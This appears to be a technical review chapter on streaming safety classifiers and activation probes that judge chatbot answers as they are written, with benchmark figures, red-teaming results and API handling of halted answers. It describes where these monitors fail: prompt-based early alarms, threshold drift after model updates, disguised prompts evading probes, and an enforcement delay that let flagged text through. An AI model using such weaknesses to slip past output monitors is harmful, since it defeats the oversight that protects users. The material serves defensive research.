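The second test is needed because some models will continue almost any prefix harmfully, so the sampling test alone could label the word "The" unsafe. Qwen3Guard-Stream therefore learns to recognise harm that has already appeared, whereas StreamGuard learns to forecast it. In use, Qwen3Guard-Stream acts only after two flagged tokens in a row.

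The streaming version of Qwen3Guard can judge an answer while it is being written, and its accuracy on complete answers is only about two points lower than Qwen3Guard-Gen's. The measure is F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The largest version, with eight billion parameters, averaged 81.1 on English answers with streaming and 83.9 without.

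The timing results are harder to interpret. Human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 harmful answers, and Qwen3Guard-Stream's first alarm fell within that sentence in almost 86% of them. But *Predict, Don't React* notes that in 91% of these answers the marked sentence was the first one. A program that flagged every answer at its second token would do at least as well. In about two thirds of 569 answers that included the model's reasoning, Qwen3Guard-Stream detected the harm within 128 tokens.

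A fairer test fixes the false alarm rate first. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) did this with the same 813 answers. When false alarms were limited to 5% of harmless answers, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 84.7% of the harmful ones with a median delay of 7 tokens. With a 1% limit, the median delay rose to 17 tokens, or about 13 English words.

#### Guards that judge the prompt

An early alarm can also mean that the guard is classifying the prompt and not the answer. Of the 144,721 harmful answers in HaloGuard's first training set, 98% were harmful from the first token, and a guard can do well on such data by using the prompt alone. To test for this, Lenin and colleagues made 332 pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which one answer turns harmful midway and the other stays safe. The first version of HaloGuard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%.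 Its median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harm began.

The remedy was a second training set of 106,043 answers, in which each safe answer was paired with a harmful answer to the same prompt. About half of the harmful answers began with safe text. In an earlier experiment without such pairs, the team had relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe. This halved false alarms, but the guard missed many more harmful answers, apparently because it had learned to treat whole topics as safe.

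The finished HaloGuard averages the weights of the models from before and after the second round of training. Its F1 over six test sets is 83.6, compared with 81.0 for the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. The comparison favours HaloGuard somewhat, because the team built its second training set partly from the guard's mistakes on those test sets. Averaging also made the guard worse at catching harm that starts midway through an answer, which a streaming guard needs to do. In an earlier round, the averaged model had a higher F1 than the retrained model alone, 81.0 against 76.3, but its recall on such harm was only 47.6%, compared with 72.6%.

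This makes some impressive figures hard to assess. *PGuard* (2026), for instance, reports that of the harmful answers its guard detected, 86.3% were flagged within the first 10% of the text. The guard may have recognized harm quickly or may have reacted to the prompt, and only a test with matched answers would show which.

#### NExT-Guard

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use no token labels. They start from Qwen3Guard-Gen, a guard model that judges complete text, and argue that its activations must already contain signs of risk at each token. To find these signs, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Because the activations come from the guard, the method needs no access to the chatbot's internals.

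The procedure needs only complete examples labelled safe or unsafe. For each example, NExT-Guard records the highest value that each feature reaches. Feature $j$ then gets the score

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of these values and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. A feature scores well if it is much stronger in unsafe examples and doesn't vary much within either group. NExT-Guard typically keeps the top 32 features. During an answer, it multiplies each feature's current value by $s_j$, adds up the results and stops the answer if the total crosses a threshold.

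Fang and colleagues report that NExT-Guard had an average F1 of 84.3 on three sets of answers, against 77.0 for the best streaming competitor, a version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. The whole lead comes from one set, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the competitor 63.7. On the other two sets the competitor was ahead, averaging 83.7 against 82.1. The result shows that a guard can work on streams without token labels, but it is weak evidence that doing without them works better than using them.

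Their timing test is more informative, because annotators marked the first harmful token in 300 answers. NExT-Guard's alarms had roughly the same distribution as the annotators' marks. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the monitor by Li and colleagues, both trained on token labels, tended to fire before the harmful text appeared. Fang and colleagues think these guards react to isolated keywords. Work on HaloGuard suggests that the prompt may also contribute.

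#### FreoStream

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check to a token-level guard, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream. When the guard flags a token, a second copy with a small set of extra weights writes a short forecast of the rest of the answer, reasons about it and gives its own verdict. The answer stops only if both verdicts are "unsafe". In the book club example, the first check might flag "believed drowned", and the second might then forecast a harmless story about clocks and let the answer continue.

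The training examples came from BeaverTails, a public set of questions and answers. Wang and colleagues rewrote the prompts as jailbreaks and cut the answers off at random points. GPT-4o wrote a forecast and a line of reasoning for each partial answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed forecasts that didn't match the real continuation.

With GPT-4o as the chatbot, the original guard wrongly blocked 28.4% of harmless answers on four test sets of sensitive-sounding requests, while FreoStream wrongly blocked 7.2%. The share of successful jailbreaks also fell, from 17.2% to 12.5%. When FreoStream ran without its second check, false alarms rose to 28.7% and jailbreak success fell slightly, to 12.0%. The second check therefore lets a few more attacks through, which seems a small drawback here given how many false alarms it prevents.

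The improvement against jailbreaks comes from a separate change to the first guard. Wang and colleagues wanted it to learn from the reasoning examples without picking up irrelevant skills such as forecasting. In training, a gradient is the direction in which to adjust the model's weights. They took the gradient $g_r$ from the reasoning examples, kept only the part that lies along the gradient $g_s$ from the token labels, and added it to $g_s$:

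$$g = g_s + \lambda_1 \frac{\langle g_r, g_s \rangle}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2}\, g_s$$

Both terms are multiples of $g_s$. If the calculation covers all the weights at once, the reasoning examples change the size of each step but not its direction. The guard may therefore have improved mainly through additional training on token labels from a larger Qwen3Guard-Stream.

The chatbot keeps writing while the second check runs. At 50 tokens a second, the user receives another 100 tokens during a two-second check unless the server holds them back. FreoStream thus reduces false alarms partly by allowing a longer delay.

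### Judging every sentence

A sentence usually gives a guard more information than a single token does, and it still arrives long before the answer is complete. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects tokens in a buffer until it reaches punctuation that ends a chunk. It then checks the whole answer up to that point while the chatbot writes the next chunk, and users see only text that has passed.

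The checks add little delay. In a simulation with answers of 160 tokens split into 16 chunks, each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the chatbot for every check would have added 576 milliseconds to an answer. Because the checks ran while the chatbot was writing, they added only 36 milliseconds in total at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. These figures are for the time to finish an answer, but the user also has to wait for the first chunk to fill before seeing any text. The buffer could become a nuisance with computer code or other text that has little punctuation.

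Sixteen checks also offer fewer chances for a false alarm than 160. If each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1.6% instead of 15%. That advantage disappears if the guard handles unfinished text badly, so Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on prefixes as well as complete answers. They built the StreamSafe dataset for this, with 62,000 full and partial conversations. They generated some of the prompts themselves and wrote both safe and unsafe answers to them with a model, and took the rest of the data from Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset. For unsafe answers, they took most prefixes from around the first harmful sentence.

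On WildGuardTest, a public test set, a version trained only on complete answers flagged 61.3% of the harmful answers within two sentences. Adding prefixes to the training raised this to 88.7%.

#### Measuring speed and false alarms

Yu and colleagues measure a guard's speed with Detection@k, the share of harmful answers it flags within the first $k$ sentences. Suppose a guard sees ten answers with spoilers and flags six in the first sentence, two in the second and one in the fifth. Its Detection@1 is 60%, its Detection@2 is 80%, and its Detection@6 is 90%. The streaming false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that the guard flags at any point. This accumulated rate is the one that matters to users, since a single alarm anywhere in an answer counts.

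The table gives Detection@2 followed by the streaming false-positive rate, both in percent. Both Qwen3Guard models have eight billion parameters. SentGuard's false-positive rate on StreamSafe is calculated from its average over the five sets.

| Test set | SentGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Qwen3Guard-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5 / 7.9 | 76.6 / 10.8 | 79.8 / 14.0 |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3 / 15.2 | 92.0 / 15.3 | 95.0 / 20.2 |
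| XSTest | 92.3 / 4.6 | 89.7 / 3.8 | 91.0 / 5.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7 / 4.5 | 52.8 / 4.0 | 71.5 / 7.9 |
| StreamSafe | 89.8 / 4.8 | 36.9 / 12.6 | 52.0 / 45.4 |

SentGuard averages 90.5% detection within two sentences and a 7.4% false-positive rate overall. The last row, StreamSafe, gives SentGuard an advantage because the same team built both and trained SentGuard on the same kind of data. Without that row, SentGuard averages 90.7% detection, against 77.8% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, with similar false-positive rates of 8.1% and 8.5%. Its detection lead is then 13 points, much of it from WildGuardTest, compared with 21 points when StreamSafe is included.

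StreamSafe also shows that false alarms add up, so a provider can't turn a good guard for complete answers into a good streaming guard just by running it more often. WildGuard, an open guard model for complete text, had an F1 of 95.4 on the full answers. When it judged the same kind of answers sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the harmless ones at some point. Many of these texts include the chatbot's reasoning, which may discuss a harmful request at length before declining it.

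The false-positive rates in the table would be far too high for a public chatbot, but they don't predict the rate on one because test sets of this kind contain many sensitive topics. The 0.38 percentage points for Constitutional Classifiers, by contrast, came from ordinary Claude.ai traffic.

Detection@k also has a weakness because it counts from the start of the answer rather than the start of the harm. If the spoiler comes in the third sentence, a guard that flags the harmless first sentence gets full credit. The false-positive rate reflects this error only if the guard also flags answers that stay harmless throughout.

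The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) introduces SingStreamBench, a benchmark for judging unfinished answers. Some of its answers are safe throughout, and the guard should not flag them. In others, background information or disclaimers come before the harmful part, and the benchmark measures how long the guard takes to flag the harm once it begins.

Even so, the choice of benchmark can determine which guard scores higher. *Run One, Get Two* compared Qwen3Guard-Stream with SingProbe, a probe by the team behind SingStreamBench. On SingStreamBench, SingProbe was better at separating harmful from harmless answers, scoring 98.6 out of 100 against 94.5. On the Qwen Team's 813 answers, with false alarms held at 5%, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 84.7% and SingProbe 71.8%. The measures differ, but each guard outscored the other on the test its own developers built. In SingProbe's case, the language model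 that marked where the harm begins in the benchmark had also annotated the probe's training data.

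## Reading the model's activations while it writes

A separate guard model has to process every word of the chatbot's answer. A provider that runs the chatbot can avoid most of this work by reading the activations that the chatbot has already computed, of which there are thousands for each token. These activations depend on the prompt and all of the answer so far. In the answer about Marta, the activations for "wrote" reflect both the member's question and the earlier words "believed drowned".

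A linear probe turns the activations into a score. If $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the probe computes

$$r_t = w \cdot a_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-r_t}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each activation and $b$ is a constant, and training sets both. The second formula converts the raw score $r_t$ to a probability between 0 and 1. For example, a model might have three activations, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, and a probe with weights 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5 and a constant of −1. The raw score is then 0.5 − 0.6 + 3.0 − 1 = 1.9, which gives a probability of 0.87.

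A real probe does the same sum with more numbers. A probe that reads 46 layers of 4,096 activations each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small guard model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many. A provider can therefore run a probe on every token of every answer with little extra computation.

### Two changes to the training

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic trained a probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. As with the 2025 classifiers, each training example had one label for the whole exchange, although the probe has to give a score at every token. The team made two changes to the usual training method.

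The first change deals with isolated spikes, any one of which can wrongly end a streamed answer. The team averaged the raw scores over a sliding window of $M$ tokens:

$$\bar r_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} r_{t-k}$$

The averaging window was $M = 16$ tokens. If 15 tokens in a window score −3 and one scores 10, the average is about −2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.10. Without averaging, the token that scores 10 would have a probability of almost 1.

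Averaging also delays detection. If the raw score jumps from −3 to 3 when the harm begins, a 16-token average takes eight tokens to reach zero. Windows much longer than 16 tokens made the probe worse. In use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score into a running value, so the server stores only one number per answer.

The second change deals with harmless beginnings. Suppose the training data contain both continuations of "Her brother, whom everyone believed drowned,", the spoiler and the harmless one. An ordinary loss pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared prefix, even though nothing in it breaks the rule. Cunningham and colleagues gave each token's error its own weight $g_t$:

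$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} g_t \left[ -H \log \bar p_t - (1 - H) \log (1 - \bar p_t) \right], \qquad g_t = \frac{e^{\bar r_t / \tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar r_{t'} / \tau}}$$

As before, $H$ is the label of the whole exchange, and $\bar p_t$ is the probability corresponding to $\bar r_t$. The constant $\tau$, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores.

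If the spoiler answer has an average score of −4 during the prefix and 2 after "wrote them", a prefix token has only about 1/400 of the weight of a spoiler token, so the probe is barely penalised for rating the prefix harmless. In a harmless answer, the same weighting penalises false alarms. If one token out of 100 scores 2 and the rest score −4, that token gets 80% of the total weight. The probe therefore learns to recognise harm once it has appeared, rather than to forecast it as the 2025 output classifier did.

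Each change lowered the share of successful attacks in tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people are hired to attack a system. Using both changes worked best and also beat the cumulative-maximum loss from 2025. The finished probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier built from the model Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so it would work poorly on its own.

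### Exchange classifiers and cascades

Further testing of the 2025 system showed that some harmful exchanges could pass both its prompt classifier and its answer classifier, because the harm was clear only when the prompt and answer were read together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It judges the prompt first, then checks the answer alongside the prompt, in batches of tokens, as the chatbot generates it. Their version, built from Claude Haiku 3.5, cost 50% more to run than the old pair, whose answer classifier was a smaller model.

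To reduce computation, they arranged two classifiers in a cascade. The first needs little computation and screens all traffic, and only the exchanges it flags go to the second, which needs more. A false alarm at the first stage adds some computation but doesn't block the user, so the provider can set the first threshold low.

If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the smaller one uses $c$, and the smaller one escalates a share $f$ of traffic, the cascade uses an average of $c + f$ units per exchange, compared with 1 for running the larger classifier on everything. In the first cascade, the smaller classifier was about a third the size of the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the average was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage used more than three quarters of this.

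The final system uses a probe as the first stage, which makes $c$ almost zero. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so average compute fell to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the raw scores of both stages, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The combination works better than either part because the two make different mistakes. On the red-teaming data, the probe's scores agreed less with the separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other.

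#### What the attackers found

Red-teamers tried to get all four systems to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The costs in the table are relative to their rebuilt version of the 2025 system.

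| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

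The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. The team gives no total for the other three systems, only the time that successful attacks took. Four attacks on the rebuilt 2025 system got it to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. These took an average of 27 hours, by the attackers' own account. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk attacks on the first cascade took 33 hours on average, and the only one on the final system took 30.

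The final system clearly needs less computation, but the evidence that it is more robust is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four vulnerabilities on average, but they would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The campaigns also differed in the model under attack, the rewards and half of the questions. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on the first cascade that answered all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the programme did, with much effort and automated tools. The absence of such an attack on the final system is therefore encouraging but not conclusive.

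The improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate, measured on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, as an 87% drop from the original system, which had a rate of 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Compared with the rebuilt version's 0.073%, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused even less. The probe mainly helped by reducing the compute the system needs, enough to run it on all traffic.

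### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind tested probes on a different task, recognising prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used activations from one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They studied only prompts, so they didn't test whether a probe could flag an answer partway through. Their main difficulty was long inputs, which a probe that follows a long conversation would also have to handle.

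The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. That works for short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. If a harmful request of 200 tokens, each scoring 5, sits in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, each scoring −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. In the tests, this kind of probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but creates another, because a million harmless tokens offer a million chances for a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise that averages over short windows and then takes the highest average. For a window of ten tokens ending at position $t$, the score is

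$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is a weight that the probe learns to make larger for relevant tokens. The probe's output is the largest $\bar v_t$ anywhere in the prompt. The window suppresses single spikes, and the maximum keeps the surrounding text from diluting a short attack.

The table compares this design with several others on long prompts. An attention probe uses the learned weights $\alpha_j$ but applies them to the whole prompt at once.

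| Check | Attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest single scores | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest window average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts worked slightly better than the window design but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. The other probes in the table were trained only on short prompts. The window design looks like the better choice for a provider that has to retrain its probes often.

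Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, with two thresholds. Prompts with a low score pass, those with a high score count as attacks, and only those in between go to a language model. Unlike Anthropic's probe, theirs can therefore refuse a prompt without a second model's check. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The weighting counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The error bars are wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

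When another model had rewritten harmful prompts to disguise them, the window probe still missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. No method in the comparison was best on every type of prompt. The findings informed the probes against cyber misuse that Google DeepMind has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

### Where token labels come from

The Qwen Team used sampled continuations to find where the harm in an answer starts, while Li and colleagues labelled tokens with a grammatical rule. To build FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts with answers, they first had a language model mark the harmful sentences in each answer. The rule then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful, and words such as "of" and "the" as harmless. In the harmful answers, it marked about a third of all words as harmful.

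In the spoiler about Marta, the rule would label both "brother" and "wrote" as harmful, although "brother" reveals nothing. A monitor trained on such labels will tend to flag a harmful sentence at its first content word. This may explain why the Streaming Content Monitor, which Li and colleagues trained on FineHarm, often flagged text before the annotated start of the harm in the NExT-Guard comparison.

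The monitor is not a probe on the chatbot. It is a separate model from the Qwen2.5 family that processes the prompt and the answer itself, so it works with any chatbot but adds the cost of a second model. During training, a second scorer judges the complete answer, and a third term in the loss links the two judgements:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}} = -\log (1 - c_{\text{whole}} + c_{\text{whole}} \, c_{\text{max}})$$

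Here $c_{\text{whole}}$ is the harm score of the complete answer and $c_{\text{max}}$ is the highest score of any token. If the whole answer scores 0.9 but the highest token score is 0.1, the loss is 1.66. If the highest token score is 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. The loss trains the monitor to score at least one token as harmful whenever it scores the whole answer as harmful.

The largest version of the monitor wrongly stopped 2.3% of the harmless answers in FineHarm's own test set. An ordinary classifier of the same size, trained on complete answers and then applied to every prefix, wrongly stopped 37%. The monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. Its accuracy doesn't carry over well to other data. *PGuard* retested it and reports an F1 score of 97.3 on FineHarm but an average of 78.2 over eight test sets. The monitor also flagged 9% of answers in a sample of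 ordinary chatbot conversations.

Kelp, a probe from Alibaba, uses the chatbot's own activations and needs no token labels. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead assumed that a harmful answer starts harmless and stays harmful once it becomes so. Training treats the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole answer. For the tokens in between, it penalises frequent changes in the score and any return from harmful to harmless.

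Kelp also has a memory, a running summary of the answer that it updates with new evidence at each token. A learned gate controls how much of the old summary is replaced. With the memory alone, Kelp scored an F1 of 84.3 on complete answers in the WildGuard test set, but F1 dropped to 50.9 when any single flagged token counted as an alarm. Training the probe with the harmless-then-harmful rule raised that second score to 83.3.

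The rule is weak on short answers. The one-word spoiler "Yes", for example, lies entirely within the stretch that Kelp learned to treat as harmless.

Kelp has 20 million parameters, more than a linear probe, but it added only 0.42 milliseconds per token, which lengthened a 1,024-token answer from 22.7 to 23.1 seconds. In another test, it cut the share of harmful answers from 16.5% to 2.0% with little loss of general quality. The team replaced each flagged answer entirely with a refusal, so this test measured how many harmful answers Kelp caught. A user watching a live stream would still have seen the words before each alarm.

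### Running a probe inside the serving engine

A small probe can slow a chatbot down by more than the time its own computation takes. Providers run models with a serving engine, software that processes many users' requests together on the same chips. If the engine pauses to fetch a probe's score, the pause delays every request in the batch. PGuard, which Alibaba published in November 2026, runs inside the serving engine SGLang and avoids most of these pauses.

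PGuard takes activations from three layers and learns how much weight to give each layer at each token. One version evaluates each token separately, while two others keep a memory of the answer, much as Kelp does. PGuard is trained on annotators' labels for segments of text, which are finer than labels for whole answers but coarser than labels for single words.

The versions with a memory update it at every token but can be set to compute a score only at every tenth. The engine collects each score while it is already working on the next tokens. If harm begins just after a score, the next score is at most nine tokens away, or about a fifth of a second at 50 tokens a second. These and other optimisations reduced the loss of output speed for one of these versions from about 5% to between 1.5% and 2%. By comparison, a second large guard model can raise the cost of serving a chatbot to 2.7 times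 the original.

The memory also improved accuracy. With the chatbot model Qwen3.5-9B, the version without a memory had an average F1 of 79.5 on answers, and the better version with a memory reached 86.0. The separate guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen scored 86.6 on the same sets.

False alarm rates are still high for a public chatbot. PGuard flagged between 4% and 6% of the answers in WildChat, a collection of real conversations, while Anthropic set its classifiers to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat exchanges. The difference is partly because PGuard covers 29 categories of risk, including insults and bad financial advice, and some WildChat answers may actually break such a broad policy.

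PGuard can also be the first stage of a cascade, in which a larger guard reviews the answers it flags. On harmless answers from another dataset, this review cut the share blocked from 0.215% to 0.056%. On answers to jailbreak prompts, it removed the false alarms, while the share of harmful answers caught stayed at 86.4%. That figure matches 19 out of 22, so the test set may have been very small. But in any cascade of this kind, including Anthropic's, the second stage can't catch harmful answers that the first stage misses, because it reviews only what the first stage flags.

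### When the traffic or the model changes

A probe's threshold may not suit traffic that differs from the traffic on which the provider set it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that thresholds set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On a new set of prompts, its probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A provider could face the same problem without changing its system if its users suddenly asked more questions about, say, poisons in crime novels.

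Updating the chatbot can also make a probe less accurate, because the probe's weights fit one particular set of activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open-weight models, updated the models and ran the old probes again. The study measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further for a particular purpose, did so in 43% to 54% of cases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast between quantization and fine-tuning.

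A probe can also fail while its AUC stays the same. In the book club example, the guard gave the spoiler 0.8 and the harmless sentence about the last chapter 0.6, and the threshold was 0.7. Suppose an update to the chatbot raises both scores by 0.15. The spoiler still scores higher, so the AUC doesn't change, but the harmless sentence now scores 0.75 and sets off the alarm.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in 18 tests with published model updates. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update and kept it the same afterward. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fallen by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in every test.

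The repairs are fairly easy, but each fixes only part of the problem. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and learned a mapping between their activations, which repaired all 111 damaged probes in the test. Shire and Kim found that such mappings preserve the ranking but often leave the false alarm rate far from its target. Using stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold brought the rate back to about 1% in all nine tests in their first group. Even then, the provider needs labelled harmful examples to measure how much harmful content the probe still detects.

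These studies scored prompts, so a provider of streamed answers would have to reset the threshold using complete harmless answers, ideally written by the new model. Kelp worked nearly as well on Qwen3-8B when it was trained on answers from a larger model of the same family instead of Qwen3-8B's own, but noticeably worse when the answers came from a Llama model. PGuard has to be retrained, and its layers chosen again, for every chatbot, even within one family.

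It is also unclear how much protection a probe adds against a determined attacker. Anthropic argues that a model's activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. But the company red-teamed the probe together with a separate classifier, so the results can't show how well the probe would have done alone. In the Gemini tests, the probe missed twice as many disguised prompts as the language model did, which is a reason for some caution.

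A company that rents a chatbot through an API can't read the chatbot's activations. It can run its own guard model and use that model's activations, as NExT-Guard does, but it then has to pay for the second model.

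## Stopping an answer midway and what follows

When a classifier flags an unfinished answer, other software has to stop the text. The app is then left with a partial answer and a conversation it may not be able to continue. Anthropic documents these steps in unusual detail, so its API is the main example here.

### A halt, step by step

Suppose that Anthropic's classifiers covered spoilers, and that one of them flagged the answer about Marta's brother at the word "wrote". The serving engine has to remove the answer from the batch of requests it is processing, so that the model computes no more tokens. The server also has to discard any tokens waiting to be sent. Otherwise, the member may still receive "them last week".

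When the classifier halts an answer midway, the stop reason "refusal" arrives in one of the last messages of the stream, an event called `message_delta`, together with an object that holds the policy category and a short explanation. Anthropic could hardly use an error code for this, because a web server sends its status code before the body of a response. By the time the classifier fires, the app has already received code 200, which means success.

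The last step is to repair the conversation history, which the app stores and sends in full to the model with each new message. If the flagged turn stays in the history, the classifiers check it again, and Anthropic warns that the refusals will continue. The developer can remove or rephrase that turn, or clear the history. Anthropic's sample program clears the history, which is simple, but a member who has been discussing the novel for an hour would have to start over.

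According to Anthropic, sending a refused request to the same model again usually produces another refusal. The model samples its words, so a second attempt could avoid the words that stopped the first, but the repeated refusals suggest that most verdicts depend on the request rather than on an unlucky choice of words.

Software can easily overlook a halt. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on the company's servers, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle. Its stop reason may be "end_turn", as if the agent had finished normally, and the object meant to hold the details can be empty. Anthropic therefore tells developers to check two fields and to treat the turn as refused if either contains "refusal". Batch jobs also count a refused request as "succeeded".

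#### Categories and costs

The category in the signal also affects the bill. Anthropic lists five:

| Category | What the request could involve | Charge if no text has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware or exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a security flaw | No |
| `bio` | Biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
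| `reasoning_extraction` | Getting the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

Some refusals have no category, and these are free if no text has appeared. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for refusals in the three categories where it measured few false alarms. The charge is meant to make large-scale probing of the safeguards expensive. The free categories presumably catch too many legitimate customers for a charge to be fair.

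If an answer is halted midway, the customer pays for the prompt and the text already sent, in every category. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A 2,000-token conversation with an answer that stops after 600 tokens would cost the customer two cents for input and three cents for output.

### A fast verdict and a slow stop

During the red-teaming of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, the implementation error mentioned earlier let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had correctly flagged the text. As a result, one participant's report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer all the forbidden questions.

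Let $r$ be the model's speed in tokens per second, $t_v$ the time from the start of the violation to the verdict, and $t_e$ the time from the verdict to the last token sent. If the server sends text immediately, the exposed text is

$$r \, (t_v + t_e)$$

Most research on streaming classifiers tries to reduce $t_v$, but the 128 tokens belong to $t_e$. At 50 tokens per second, they add a delay of about 2.6 seconds, or nearly 100 words. In the timing test described earlier, Qwen3Guard-Stream reached its verdict after a median of 7 tokens when false alarms were limited to 5%. With a 128-token delay in enforcement, the user would receive about 135 tokens of the violation. A classifier that needed only one token would reduce this to 129.

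A benchmark for classifiers can't detect such an error, because it records when the score crosses the threshold and not what the user receives. The provider has to test the whole service, for instance by sending a prompt that is certain to trigger the classifier and comparing the time of the verdict with the time the last token reaches the app. This test is still necessary if the service uses a buffer, because the server might stop the model but then send the buffered text to the user.

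Enforcement can also be missing altogether, in which case the quality of the classifiers makes no difference. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use turned off both blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges for about 50,000 outside contractors. Without those logs, nobody could find the flagged exchanges later except by going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic eventually had Claude Sonnet 5 go through the contractors' messages.

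### Passing the request to another model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model offered to selected partners with fewer safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing one). When they flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is "a far better experience" than a refusal from Fable.

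In Anthropic's own apps the switch to a fallback model is normally automatic, but developers who use the API have to request it. They can let Anthropic choose the model based on the policy category, or name up to three models to try in order. With the automatic choice, some refusals still stand. For a request to reproduce the model's reasoning, for example, Anthropic recommends no other model and tells developers to change the prompt. If the fallback model is overloaded, the app gets the original refusal, so a busy service may refuse requests it would have answered at a quieter time.

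The fallback model has safeguards too. If it declines as well, the request goes to the next model on the list, and if they all decline, the user gets the last refusal.

#### Before the first word or midway

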